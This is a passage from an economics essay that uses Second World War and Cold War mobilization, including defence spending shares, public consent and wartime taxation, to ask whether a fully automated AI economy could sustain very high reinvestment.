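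Research is more likely than any of the factories to have produced a lasting return, because many people can use an idea without using it up. Gross and Sampat find that wartime contracts led to more high-technology firms and jobs around the country, and permanently shifted American invention towards the fields the government had funded. This shift did not necessarily increase the total amount of invention. *The Economics of War* (2026) models an economy where output is proportional to capital, as in the growth equation. In the model, military spending crowds out civilian investment but also encourages innovation, so growth is fastest at some intermediate level of spending. That level depends on parameters chosen for a simulation, and we cannot use the model to determine how close the wartime powers came to it.

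In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff (2025) finds Field persuasive but suggests that success in the war may have made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund them. His main evidence is the patent record of his father, a rubber chemist who averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war and 1.8 a year after it. Rockoff attributes most of that increase to the growth of his father's company.

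### The feasibility dispute of 1942

At one point, American planners did have to weigh new factories directly against weapons. In early 1942 the government set up the War Production Board. The economist Robert Nathan led its small planning committee, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, ran its research section. At the committee's first meeting in February, Nathan presented an estimate that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 to 110 billion. For 1943 the estimate was $60 billion out of about $125 billion.

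The schedules for 1942 had grown from $35 billion in December, which was feasible, to $47 billion, because officials had enlarged the programmes for ships, aid to allies and new plant. The $40 billion limit covered construction as well as munitions, so a new factory used up capacity that could have gone to tanks. Donald Nelson, the head of the Board, decided to aim for $47 billion anyway. In March two officers warned the armed services' munitions board that some new plants would stand idle for lack of equipment or raw materials, and that there would be tanks without guns.

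The shortages came within months. Scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly in the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials ran out, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official American history. In September the economists set out their case in a long report that infuriated General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply. After two weeks of argument, according to HistoryNet, the military agreed that its targets should not far exceed industry's maximum output. Nelson in turn accepted a new system for allocating materials, in which the services would take part. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) reports that Kuznets and Nathan's economic analysis also preceded a key decision on how large the armed forces should be.

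A little algebra shows why the end of the war mattered so much to this choice. Suppose that a plant takes L years to build, that each unit of output spent on it then yields q units of munitions a year, and that the war will last another T years. Ignoring wear, the plant makes up for the munitions it displaced only if

q(T − L) > 1, or T > L + 1/q

With q = 0.8, as in the worked example, a plant that takes a year to build breaks even only if the war lasts at least two and a quarter years from the start of construction. A plant begun in February 1942 would break even in May 1944, and one begun in February 1943 would break even in May 1945, the month the war in Europe ended. Nobody knew that date in advance, but the government built early. Its spending on industrial buildings peaked at $3.4 billion in 1942 and was down to $1.2 billion by 1944. An automated economy with no end date in view would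 have far less reason to stop building, since almost any plant would have time to repay its cost.

Nathan and Kuznets were right about 1942 but much too pessimistic about the longer run. Ilzetzki notes that they had also doubted the country's capacity to meet President Roosevelt's 1940 goal of 50,000 aircraft. In 1944 alone it produced about 96,000. Their methods worked well for the coming year, when factories and production methods could not change much. Over several years both changed a great deal, which is a reason for caution about any estimate of industrial growth that holds technology fixed.

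### Weapons plants and machines that make machines

The machine tool industry was the part of the war economy most like a self-expanding one. Its shops used general-purpose tools, unlike the munitions plants they supplied, so they could in principle have kept making tools to make more tools. Their output grew very quickly for a time, reaching an annual rate of 365,000 tools in August 1942, about 50 times the Depression level. By 1944 it had dropped to less than half that rate, although aircraft production was still rising. Once the munitions plants had their equipment, there was little military reason to keep enlarging the tool industry.

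How machine makers divide their output matters here as much as the total amount of investment. Say that they keep a fraction a of the machines they build and send the rest to munitions plants. Their own capital then grows at

aq − d

With q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, they have to keep an eighth of their output to replace what wears out. If they keep half, their capital grows by 30% a year. If they keep nothing, it shrinks by 10% a year, even while munitions plants are adding new machines and the country's investment share looks high.

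The American war economy therefore compounded very little. It built new capacity in a short burst, mostly over by the end of 1942, and then used that capacity to make weapons. The research contracts may have brought a larger return, but nobody has measured it in terms comparable with s or g.

A jig for bomber wings was worth little after the war because it was specialized and demand for bombers had fallen. A production line for robot gearboxes is just as specialized, and it would be worth just as little if people stopped building robots. In a growing automated economy, though, it would keep its value because its gearboxes would go into the robots that build the next production line.

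## How long the diversion lasted

The huge military shares of output disappeared when the war ended and demand for bombers collapsed. The United States devoted more than a third of its output to defence for only three years. Britain, which entered the war earlier, kept its share above half for four years.

The American figures below come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which give defence spending as a percentage of GDP for fiscal years, which then ended in June. The British figures come from Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988). He divides military spending by net national product, which excludes the output needed to replace worn-out capital, so his shares are somewhat higher. By his measure, the American share peaked at 47 per cent.

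| Year | United States, % of GDP | Britain, % of net national product |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | – | 7 |
| 1939 | – | 16 |
| 1940 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 1941 | 5.6 | 55 |
| 1942 | 17.8 | 54 |
| 1943 | 37.0 | 57 |
| 1944 | 37.8 | 56 |
| 1945 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 1946 | 19.2 | – |
| 1947 | 5.5 | – |
| 1948 | 3.6 | – |

Britain relied on net imports to keep this up even for four years. Without them, the peak drops from 57 to 47 per cent. Many of these imports came from the United States. One automated country could perhaps draw on the output of others in the same way, but the world as a whole could not.

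In 1942 the Soviet Union put two-thirds of its national income into the war from its own resources, after that income had fallen by more than two-fifths in two years. Harrison thinks it could not have kept this up for more than a year, and that it had to ease the burden in 1943 to go on fighting. Britain was limited by its number of people. Each soldier needed roughly one worker in the defence industries and two more in the civilian economy, so further recruitment would have left either the war workers without necessities or the soldiers without weapons.

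An automated economy would not face the wartime shortage of people. But the wartime powers also found resources in several ways that work for only a few years, and most of these would stop working in an automated economy too.

### Resources that a country can use only once

The American war effort took little from consumption. Mason and Bossie (2020), in *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, calculate that between 1940 and 1944 yearly military production rose by an amount equal to about 80 per cent of prewar GDP. Civilian production fell by only about 10 per cent of prewar GDP, and almost all of the fall was in investment and non-military government output.

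These figures probably make the war years look better than they were. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, points out that many durable goods were unavailable at any price, that the quality of other goods fell, and that manufacturers dropped their cheaper lines, which forced poorer families to buy more expensive ones. He still concludes that the war did not seriously damage American living standards.

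Mason and Bossie attribute about half of the growth in output to extra labour and the other half to higher output per hour. The armed forces, war factories and civilian government took on about 13 million people. Around 5 million had been unemployed, and another 8 million, many of them women, had not been in the labour force. Those who already had jobs worked longer hours. A country can do this only once, because after the unemployed have found work there is nobody left to hire. A fully automated economy could make a similar one-time gain by running its machines around the clock.

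Households also put off purchases. From the summer of 1941 the government limited and then banned production of cars, refrigerators and many other durable goods. People kept using what they had and saved their money to buy new things after the war.

Suppose, for example, that refrigerators last 12 years and that households own equal numbers of every age. If the factories stop making them, a twelfth of the original stock wears out each year. After four years a third of the refrigerators are gone, but households have lost on average only a sixth of the use they would have had over that time. Meanwhile, the country has had the factories' whole capacity for something else. After 12 years there are no refrigerators left. If production stays stopped for 20 years, households lose 70 per cent of the use they would have had over the whole period.

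Maintenance is much the same. Landlords under rent control put off repairs, which does little harm over a year or two but a lot over twenty. The owners of an automated economy could gain very little by neglecting their machines. In the worked example, where capital is 125 and q is 0.8, skipping a year's replacement frees 12.5 of output but lowers later output by 10 a year. If the owners use the 12.5 to build new machines, they end up with no more capital than before. They could still neglect houses and other things that people use directly, but not for decades.

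Governments also postponed part of the cost by borrowing. Rockoff notes that this made some economic sense because everyone regarded the war as a temporary emergency, so the government could spread the taxes over later years. Borrowing makes less sense when the need is long-lasting or permanent. If the economy did not grow, a government that borrowed 20 per cent of national income every year would owe four years' national income after twenty years, before interest.

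People also cooperated more readily because they expected the diversion to end. American unions had promised not to strike for the duration of the war, and a wave of strikes followed Japan's surrender. Rockoff describes price controls and rationing as "wasting assets", meaning that public support for them declined as they were used.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much duration matters. Take a 40-year horizon over which consumption would otherwise stay level, and count a year's consumption the same whenever it comes. A 30 per cent cut for four years then costs

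0.30 × 4/40 = 3 per cent

of total consumption. The same cut for twenty years costs 15 per cent. The real difference is probably more than fivefold. When people cut their spending for four years, much of what they give up is new cars and refrigerators, and the old ones mostly go on working. Over twenty years the old ones wear out, and the fall in spending becomes a fall in living standards of about the same size.

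### The Cold War as a longer test

A few years after the war, American officials considered a much longer diversion. Drew's *NSC-68* describes how, in 1950, a small group in the Departments of State and Defense, including Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, worked out a strategy against the Soviet Union. Their report was the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

Nitze's group used the Second World War as evidence that the United States could afford a far larger military build-up. It was putting about 22 per cent of its gross national product into military spending, foreign aid and investment. In an emergency, they wrote, it could put in more than 50 per cent, as it had during the war. They added that personal consumption had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944, so a build-up might not lower living standards. They wanted a programme that the country could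 sustain for as long as necessary.

A reader might draw much the same inference from wartime shares to an automated economy, and it would have the same weakness. The war was good evidence that the country could reach a high share, but the country had held that share for only about three years.

Hopes for a painless build-up also depended on idle resources. The National Security Council report counted about 4.75 million unemployed in March 1950 and projected that gross national product could soon grow from about $255 billion to $300 billion. If the military had taken all of that increase, its share of output would have reached only about a fifth.

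The government had not yet approved the report when the Korean War broke out in June 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The defence share then rose from 5.0 per cent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 14.2 per cent in 1953. It seems to have taken an actual war to raise spending this much, and the 1953 share was still well under half the 1944 level.

Nitze's group had warned that a disastrous situation might arise in 1954. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, rejected arming for a particular year of greatest danger. He argued that the rivalry could last for decades, that the country needed forces it could afford over the long haul, and that too heavy a burden would damage the economy those forces were supposed to protect. His administration relied more on nuclear weapons and cut conventional forces. The defence share fell to 10.0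 per cent by 1956 and 9.3 per cent by 1960, partly because the fighting in Korea had ended. It rose again during the Vietnam War, but only from 7.4 per cent in 1965 to 9.5 per cent in 1968, and by 1972 it was down to 6.7 per cent.

These figures show the highest share the country sustained for a given length of time. For each length, the table lists the run of consecutive years between 1940 and 1972 with the highest minimum share.

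| Length of run | Defence share never below | Fiscal years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37.8% of GDP | 1944 |
| 3 years | 37.0% | 1943–45 |
| 5 years | 17.8% | 1942–46 |
| 10 years | 9.3% | 1952–61 |
| 20 years | 7.4% | 1951–70 |

The share of GDP that the United States diverted for twenty years was about a fifth of the share it diverted for three. The smaller share still added up to more, because the yearly shares from 1951 to 1972 sum to about 209 per cent of one year's GDP, against 136 per cent for 1941 to 1945. Rockoff suggests that a smaller war such as Vietnam is a better guide than the Second World War to policies that cost a small part of national output every year for a long time. A reinvestment drive would need to sustain the Second World War share for as long as the Cold War one lasted, and neither period is a precedent for that.

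Nitze's group had also hoped to pay for the build-up out of economic growth, and this worked for a short while. Before adjusting for inflation, defence took about 40 per cent of the increase in GDP between 1950 and 1953, but about 3 per cent of the increase between 1953 and 1972. Meanwhile, federal spending on pensions, health, education and similar purposes rose from 3.2 to 9.1 per cent of GDP.

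The country may still have been able to spend more. Nitze's group thought that American military strength depended less on what the economy could produce than on how the country decided to use it. Once a nuclear arsenal is large enough to deter an attack, further weapons add little, and no weapon pays for itself as a machine does. The Cold War shares therefore measure what Americans chose to spend under a lasting threat, which may be well below what they could have spent.

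The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on the military, but we do not know exactly how large. The National Security Council report put the share at 13.8 per cent in 1949. Official Soviet budgets concealed most military spending, so American analysts had to count weapons and soldiers and estimate what each cost in roubles. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it concluded that Soviet weapons were more expensive to make than it had thought. Its estimates for the 1980s were around 15–17 per cent, and some outside economists argued for 20–25 per cent. The size of the Soviet economy was also disputed, and if the CIA overestimated it, the true share was higher.

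Even 25 per cent would be only a third of the 76 per cent that Harrison gives for 1943, a figure that includes supplies from abroad. A government that did not have to win elections thus kept up a larger military share than the American one, but still nothing close to its wartime peak. (Soviet investment took another quarter of output in 1949, and high investment in peacetime has a longer record than high military spending.)

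### When a short sacrifice might be enough

One reply is that a reinvestment drive might not require decades of sacrifice. In the earlier example, consumption returns to its old level after 1.9 years even though the owners never lower s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this reply by estimating that a robot population could double within months even if its growth were self-funded. The hardship could then last only a few years even if the share stayed high for decades.

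How few depends on q and on how long new capital takes to build. Suppose that an automated economy is just replacing its worn-out machines, and people then give up a fraction x of their consumption to pay for new ones. Consumption was (q − d)K, so the capital stock starts to grow at

g = x(q − d)

Consumption keeps its new, lower share of output and grows at the same rate. It is back at its old level after

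t = −ln(1 − x) / [x(q − d)] years

For a 30 per cent cut this comes to about 1.19/(q − d). The table uses d = 0.1, and its last column assumes that new machines start work two years after the owners pay for them.

| Capital productivity q | Growth rate without delay | Years until consumption recovers, no delay | Years with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
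| 0.3 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

The reply works well in the top row. With q = 0.5, the value suggested by today's American factories, and a two-year delay, people would wait about as long as the Second World War lasted. With q = 0.2, they would wait for most of a generation. Postponing purchases and repairs made the war years easier, but people could not keep doing so for nearly that long.

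A two-year delay also means that people see no return for two years after the cut, when they would have most reason to doubt the plan. Low q and long delays could occur together, because a shortage of one slow-to-build input, such as advanced chips, would leave other machines idle, which would lower q while the owners waited for new chip factories.

People might not have to cut their consumption. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the move from today's economy to one that makes mostly capital goods, holding consumption fixed so that living standards do not fall. Energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, could double within roughly four years of full automation, but not within the first two, because the industries that make capital goods start out so small.

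The earlier example shows how a high share can build up in this way. With q = 0.8 and d = 0.1, suppose that people cut consumption by just 5 per cent, from 87.5 to about 83, and then hold it there while all other output goes into machines. After t years the capital stock is

K = 125 × (0.95 + 0.05e^(0.7t))

Output doubles in about 4.3 years. By then the investment share has risen from about 17 to 58 per cent without a second cut in consumption. Doubling takes 7.6 years with q = 0.5 and about 30 years with q = 0.2.

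This is close to what Nitze's group proposed in 1950, which was to leave living standards unchanged and divert the growth in output. It would cause much less hardship than a 30 per cent cut, but people would have to go years without any increase in consumption while output doubled. Reinvestment would take all of the growth during that time, whereas defence took about 3 per cent of American growth between 1953 and 1972.

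## Existential threat and public consent

Whether people would accept years of low or flat consumption depends partly on what they think would happen otherwise. In the Second World War the alternative was defeat, and most people thought that far worse than going without new cars or refrigerators.

In the earlier example of a 30 per cent cut lasting four years, people give up 1.2 years' worth of ordinary consumption. As a rough illustration, suppose that defeat would have taken away half of their consumption for forty years, or 20 years' worth. The cut is then worth making if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than 1.2/20, or 6 percentage points. Counting death, occupation and the loss of freedom would lower this threshold. A peacetime reinvestment drive has no defeat to avert, so its supporters have to justify it by what the new machines will produce.

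The threat also changed what American politicians could do. In 1939 a federal deficit of 2.8 per cent of GDP was highly controversial, but wartime deficits of more than 20 per cent caused little concern. Before Pearl Harbor, most Americans did not want to join the war, and, as Rockoff describes, neither the government nor the tyre companies would pay for an adequate stockpile of natural rubber, although most of the supply came from Asian plantations that fighting could cut off.

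Leaders had to build public support even after war began. In *Excerpt from A Good War*, taken from a book that urges Canada to mobilize against climate change, Klein writes that Canadians were not ready to rally in 1939 and that it took leadership to persuade them. Rockoff believes that Washington borrowed so heavily partly to hide the cost of the war, and he notes that people tended to blame the resulting inflation on profiteers. Public support for the war therefore doesn't prove that people would have accepted its full cost if they had seen it clearly.

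### Consent that depends on other people

A threat to the whole country does not explain why any one person makes a sacrifice, because a single household's taxes or a single soldier will almost never decide a war. The political scientist Margaret Levi (1997) points out that the benefits of winning could not possibly outweigh losing one's life. She argues that most citizens of democracies still consent when they believe that the government and other citizens are treating them fairly.

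Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, writes that people look for a government that keeps its promises, makes decisions by procedures they consider fair, and can punish free-riders, who enjoy a benefit without contributing to it. She uses the term contingent consent for volunteering on these terms, and quasi-voluntary compliance for contributions that the law requires but people make mainly out of confidence and a sense of duty.

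Fairness among citizens matters because people who would otherwise contribute become less willing when they find that others are not contributing, as Levi (1997) argues in *The Contingencies of Consent*. Suppose that 30 out of 100 taxpayers would pay whatever the others did, and 10 would pay only if forced. The other 60 would pay if enough people did, and the number they require is spread evenly between 50 and 90. If 90 people pay, that is enough for all 60, and the arrangement is stable. Now suppose that five of the unconditional payers begin to evade. That leaves 85 people paying, so those who required more than 85 stop too, leaving about 77. About 11 more then stop, and the process continues until only 25 people pay. If the government had caught the first five evaders, it would have kept the consent of the 60 conditional payers.

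Canada shows that consent can fail in one part of a country even when the whole country faces the same enemy. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, while French speakers resisted service in both world wars. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they expected officers to give orders only in English. They also believed the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded. According to Levi (2009), in *Giving and Refusing Consent*, the government's decision to impose conscription anyway in 1917 infuriated much of the French-speaking community and deepened the rift between the two groups.

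### Taxing the rich to make the burden fair

Conscription raised a question of fairness because governments took young men's labour, and often their lives, while factory owners kept their factories and sold more. In the United States, real corporate profits after tax matched their 1929 level in 1940 and exceeded it every year through 1944. Rockoff calls the mobilization a "gold rush" because federal contracts covered a firm's costs and guaranteed it a profit.

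The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage think this imbalance explains the very high taxes of the period. *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* collects their data on top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries. Some people defend high taxes on the rich by saying that a dollar means less to a rich person, and opponents reply that everyone should pay the same rate. Scheve and Stasavage find it more persuasive to argue that the rich should pay more when the state has favoured them. Mass conscription made this compensatory argument hard to answer. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour.

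Top income tax rates rose quickly around the First World War. Canada's went from 21.9 per cent in 1917 to 72.5 per cent in 1920, and France's from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1919. Michigan Radio, which quotes these figures from Scheve and Stasavage's book, adds that rates rose less in countries that stayed neutral or mobilized fewer troops. In the Second World War, top rates in some countries went above 90 per cent.

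Governments' need for money does not explain why they took so much of it from the rich. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve points out that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. The later record also fits his view. Tax revenue in the countries he and Stasavage studied grew from an average of 20 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 43 per cent by the end of the century. Top rates on the rich fell over the same period, as the mass wars receded and the argument for compensation weakened.

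In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) use data from up to 18 countries and find that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. In their account, the rich expect a war to destroy some of their wealth, so they want lower taxes just when conscripts want them to pay more.

An automated economy would not conscript workers to run its machines. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that even war will revive the old compensatory argument, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. But a reinvestment drive could produce its own compensatory argument. In the worked example, total consumption drops from 87.5 to 47.5 and then climbs to about 235 after five years. Suppose that a tenth of the population owns all the machines, that everyone consumes the same amount at first, and that the owners keep all the later gains.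 The consumption of the other nine-tenths would fall from 78.75 to 42.75 and stay there, while the owners' consumption would rise from 4.75 to about 192.

The owners in this example do not need contingent consent, because an owner who consumes less gets more machines whatever anyone else does. People without machines are closer to the conscript's position, because they give something up and have to trust others to share the result. A government could tax the owners and invest the money in publicly owned machines, which would leave the investment share as high as before. Dorr and Shin's finding suggests that this would be difficult, since people who owned nearly all the productive capital would have great resources to resist it.

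### What happened when the threat ended

American tolerance of shortages fell quickly after Japan surrendered. Ranchers expected price controls on meat to end soon, so they held back their animals to wait for higher prices. The resulting shortages angered the public. Civilians had eaten more meat during the war than before it, so years of hunger cannot explain the anger. Republicans won back the House of Representatives in 1946, and Rockoff treats the messy end of the controls as a main reason voters did not want to keep a planned economy in peacetime. The election had many causes, but people who had put up with shortages for the sake of victory saw less reason to do so afterwards.

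Levi also argues that people in a crisis often agree on new rules about what they owe one another, but that these rules erode once calm returns or when interest groups undermine them. In a reinvestment drive the gains come after the sacrifice, so a promise to share them would have to outlast the mood in which politicians made it.

### The same precedent without an enemy

Climate campaigners have already cited the wartime precedent, although their cause involves no enemy army. Korhonen and Karvinen review the best-known proposals for "climate mobilization" and date the first explicit comparison with the war to 2001.

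Rockoff (2016) examines how far the American war economy can serve as a model for responding to climate change. He is optimistic about the engineering, since the country built its wartime plants and pipelines quickly and mostly with known technology. He is much less hopeful about the politics, because this speed depended on an overwhelming consensus that the country faced an immediate threat to its existence. Only major wars have produced that consensus in the United States. He suggests that people will make great sacrifices against a human enemy who attacks their territory, but doubts that they would do the same against a threat they cannot picture as a person.

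Climate policies that cost a small share of output each year for decades might not need the consensus of 1942. He likens them to smaller wars such as Vietnam and Iraq. But even a small share doesn't guarantee consent, as the Vietnam War provoked mass protest, partly over the draft. The gradual route to high investment begins with a 5 per cent cut in consumption, so its cost would at first be similar to that of one of these smaller wars. By the time output had doubled, however, investment would take more than half of it.

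Delina and Diesendorf (2013), in *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?*, examine how several countries reorganized their economies during the war. They find useful lessons in how governments raised money and moved workers into new jobs, but wartime governments did much of this without democratic processes, which they consider a severe limitation. To remedy this, they propose a ministry to direct the transition and an independent body to oversee the ministry and set dates for its special powers to begin and end.

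The writer David Roberts doubts that such powers would end on time. In Grist's *What would wartime mobilization to fight climate change look like*, he asks how a country could leave a wartime footing when its enemy, climate change, can never surrender. A reinvestment drive would also lack a clear end point, because an economy can always grow further.

Diesendorf himself has said that majority support is almost certain in a defensive war but unlikely for climate action in countries with powerful fossil fuel interests. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Laurence Delina* quotes him as also expecting pressure to spend money on sea walls and quick fixes instead of on cutting emissions. So people can agree that a threat is real and still disagree about what to do. The same could happen with AI, where a frightened public might prefer a treaty or a ban to a faster build-out.

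The climate case probably makes reinvestment look harder than it would be. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries and later generations, and Roberts notes that the next fifty years of warming are largely settled already. New machines in a fully automated economy could pay for themselves within a few years, and the country that built them would get the output. Still, campaigners have invoked the war for more than two decades and no country has mobilized against climate change on anything near that scale, so comparing a cause to a war evidently doesn't win it the same public support.

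### Rivalry between states

A rival state is the most likely equivalent of a wartime enemy in the case of AI. Binder argues that countries would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, because military power depends on industrial capacity. If an automated economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start can produce four times as much as its rival.

Shulman makes a similar case in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Rob Wiblin asks him why a society that struggles to build nuclear power plants would allow construction on such a vast scale. Shulman replies that a country that turned down nuclear power lost some cheap electricity and had dirtier air, but did not risk losing the Cold War. Every great power, however, either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. He expects automated industry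 to create similar military pressure, along with much larger profits. If the United States held back, a country like the United Arab Emirates could invite the factories in, and its success would push others to follow.

The growth equation shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and both have q = 0.8 and d = 0.1. The first invests 52.5 per cent of output and grows at 0.32 a year, while the second invests 32.5 per cent and grows at 0.16. The first country's output is 2.2 times the second's after five years and about five times after ten. People in the second country consume more at the start, but they may not feel safe.

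But countries in a military race also build weapons, which do not compound. If consumption takes a fraction c of output and weapons take a fraction m, the growth rate is

g = (1 − c − m)q − d

With q = 0.8, each extra 10 per cent of output that goes to weapons lowers growth by 8 percentage points. The table is for an economy in which consumption stays at 47.5 per cent of output, output starts at 100 a year and weapons do not wear out.

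| Share of output spent on weapons | Growth rate per year | Yearly output after 5 years | Weapons built in 5 years | Yearly output after 10 years | Weapons built in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 495 | 0 | 2,453 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 332 | 97 | 1,102 | 418 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 223 | 153 | 495 | 494 |
| 40% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

A country that expects to fight within five years gets the most weapons by spending 40 per cent of its output on them, roughly the American share in 1944, but its economy then stops growing. A country that expects ten years of peace does better with 20 per cent. This is a serious problem for the idea that rivalry could replace war, because the close, obvious threat that makes people most willing to sacrifice also gives governments the most reason to buy weapons. A distant threat leaves more output for building machines, but it may not persuade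 people to consume less.

Binder points out that the same machines can build houses or drones, so a country could expand its industry first and arm later. If the country in the top row switched 40 per cent of its output to weapons after five years, it would build 198 a year, almost as many as the country in the bottom row had built in all five years. Until then it would have nothing to fight with, and its rival might attack. A nuclear deterrent might make waiting safer. During the Cold War, the nearest historical test, the United States never invested close to half of its output. But its economy was limited by labour, so it had much less to gain from doing so.

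Governments might also agree to slow down. Shulman thinks that a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers can reduce their fear of one another, and that even enthusiasts for growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month. But each side would worry about the other going faster. Binder is more sceptical, because an agreement between the United States and China would also have to stop every other country from building the machines. They may be right that restraint is hard, but diplomacy can ease a rivalry, so rivalry is a less dependable source of pressure than an invasion.

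### Consent to a different economy

Rivalry could persuade governments and company owners without persuading the public. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

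Many Americans therefore already see AI itself as an existential threat. That fear is a reason to build fewer of the chips and robots that a reinvestment drive would need, whereas fear of the enemy in 1942 was a reason to produce more. For now, these polls give little evidence that the public is ready to be mobilized. However, the pollsters did not ask whether people would consume less to keep ahead of a rival country, and the answers could change after a shock, as American opinion about entering the war did after Pearl Harbor.

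Residents in many parts of the United States have also opposed new data centres near their homes, often because of electricity bills, water use or noise, even though nobody has asked them to cut their total consumption by 30 per cent. Shulman acknowledges that rich countries often block construction, and that legal limits have pushed housing prices in cities such as New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of building. He argues that the gains from automated industry would be so large that some places would welcome it. That may be enough for growth to continue somewhere, but it doesn't mean that people living beside the new mines, power stations and factories would agree to them.

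Even if nobody had to consume less, a country might still need public consent to transform its economy. Wiblin suggests that people whose incomes had multiplied within a few years might want to slow down, because they would have more to lose and the world would feel unstable. Shulman agrees that very fast growth would strain political institutions. He compares it to electing a British prime minister in 1800 and leaving him in office for the whole Industrial Revolution. Even at the worked example's slower rate of 0.32 a year, output would grow by a factor of 3.6 between American presidential elections, so voters who had agreed to the first round of building could find the country very different when they voted again.

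Wartime mobilization did not require people to consent to a permanent change in the economy. They expected the car factories to go back to making cars, and most did. The war also gave work to millions of unemployed people and made almost everyone's labour more valuable. Full automation would do the reverse, with no return to the old economy afterwards. Some people would welcome more income and less work, but others would object to losing their occupations, or to depending on whoever controlled the machines, however much they could buy.

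Citizens' objections might also carry less weight than in the 1940s. Wartime governments sought consent partly because they needed willing soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Binder warns that full automation could remove this need, leaving states like rulers who live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Such a government could keep reinvestment high even if most of its citizens wanted it to stop.

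## State coercion and what would replace it

Wartime governments used compulsion as well as consent. American car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, on the orders of the War Production Board, and did not resume until 1945. The government rationed the cars still in stock to doctors and other people with a priority need. From 1943 the Board divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among the armed services and other agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors. A manufacturer with no allotment of steel could make nothing for its civilian customers, however eager they were to buy.

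Governments also directed people. The United States drafted about ten million men. Britain went further. It gave its Minister of Labour the power to send any adult to any job, and from December 1941 it conscripted unmarried women in their twenties for the auxiliary services, civil defence or industry. Congress never passed a law compelling civilian work, so American employers attracted workers mainly with higher wages.

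This left millions of people earning good money with little to buy. Taxes took some of their income. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did by the end of the war. War bonds absorbed some of the rest. Price controls stopped people from bidding up the prices of what remained in the shops, and rationing shared out meat, sugar and petrol.

The American government was also a guaranteed buyer, so a company that converted its factory ran little risk that its tanks would go unsold.

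A fully automated economy would have no workers to direct, but something would still have to limit consumption and someone would have to buy the machines. In the 1940s most income went to wage earners, who would have spent most of it, so governments had to take the money or restrict what it could buy. Under full automation, most income would go to the owners of machines. If they chose to save it, the investment share could rise without rationing.

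### Saving by source of income

In the 1950s the economist Nicholas Kaldor linked a country's saving to the way it divides its income. Let labour earn a share L of all income, and let workers save a fraction w of their wages and owners a fraction p of their profits. Total saving, as a share of income, is then

s = L × w + (1 − L) × p

Saving here includes the money that replaces worn-out capital, so it equals the investment share if all of it goes into capital. Suppose, for illustration, that workers save 5 per cent of their income and owners save 60 per cent. When labour earns 60 per cent of total income, total saving is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 27 per cent. When labour earns 5 per cent, it is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 60, or about 57 per cent.

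In this example, workers' consumption has dropped from 57 per cent of output to less than 5 per cent, while owners' consumption has risen from 16 to 38 per cent. Neither group has become thriftier. Workers consume less because they have lost their income, so the reduction does not require their agreement.

The result depends heavily on the owners' saving rate. The table keeps the workers' rate at 5 per cent.

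| Owners' saving rate | Total saving if labour earns 60% of income | Total saving if labour earns 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 19% |
| 40% | 19% | 38% |
| 60% | 27% | 57% |
| 80% | 35% | 76% |

In the top row, an automated economy with q = 0.5 and d = 0.1 would not quite replace what wears out, so it would slowly shrink.

The formula also assigns separate saving rates to wages and profits, although one person can earn both. The economist Luigi Pasinetti pointed out in 1962 that workers who save acquire capital and earn profits too. If millions of former workers lived on small dividends, they would probably spend most of them, and the owners' saving rate would be well below 60 per cent. A high rate is more likely if a few rich people own most of the capital, or if companies keep their profits instead of paying them out.

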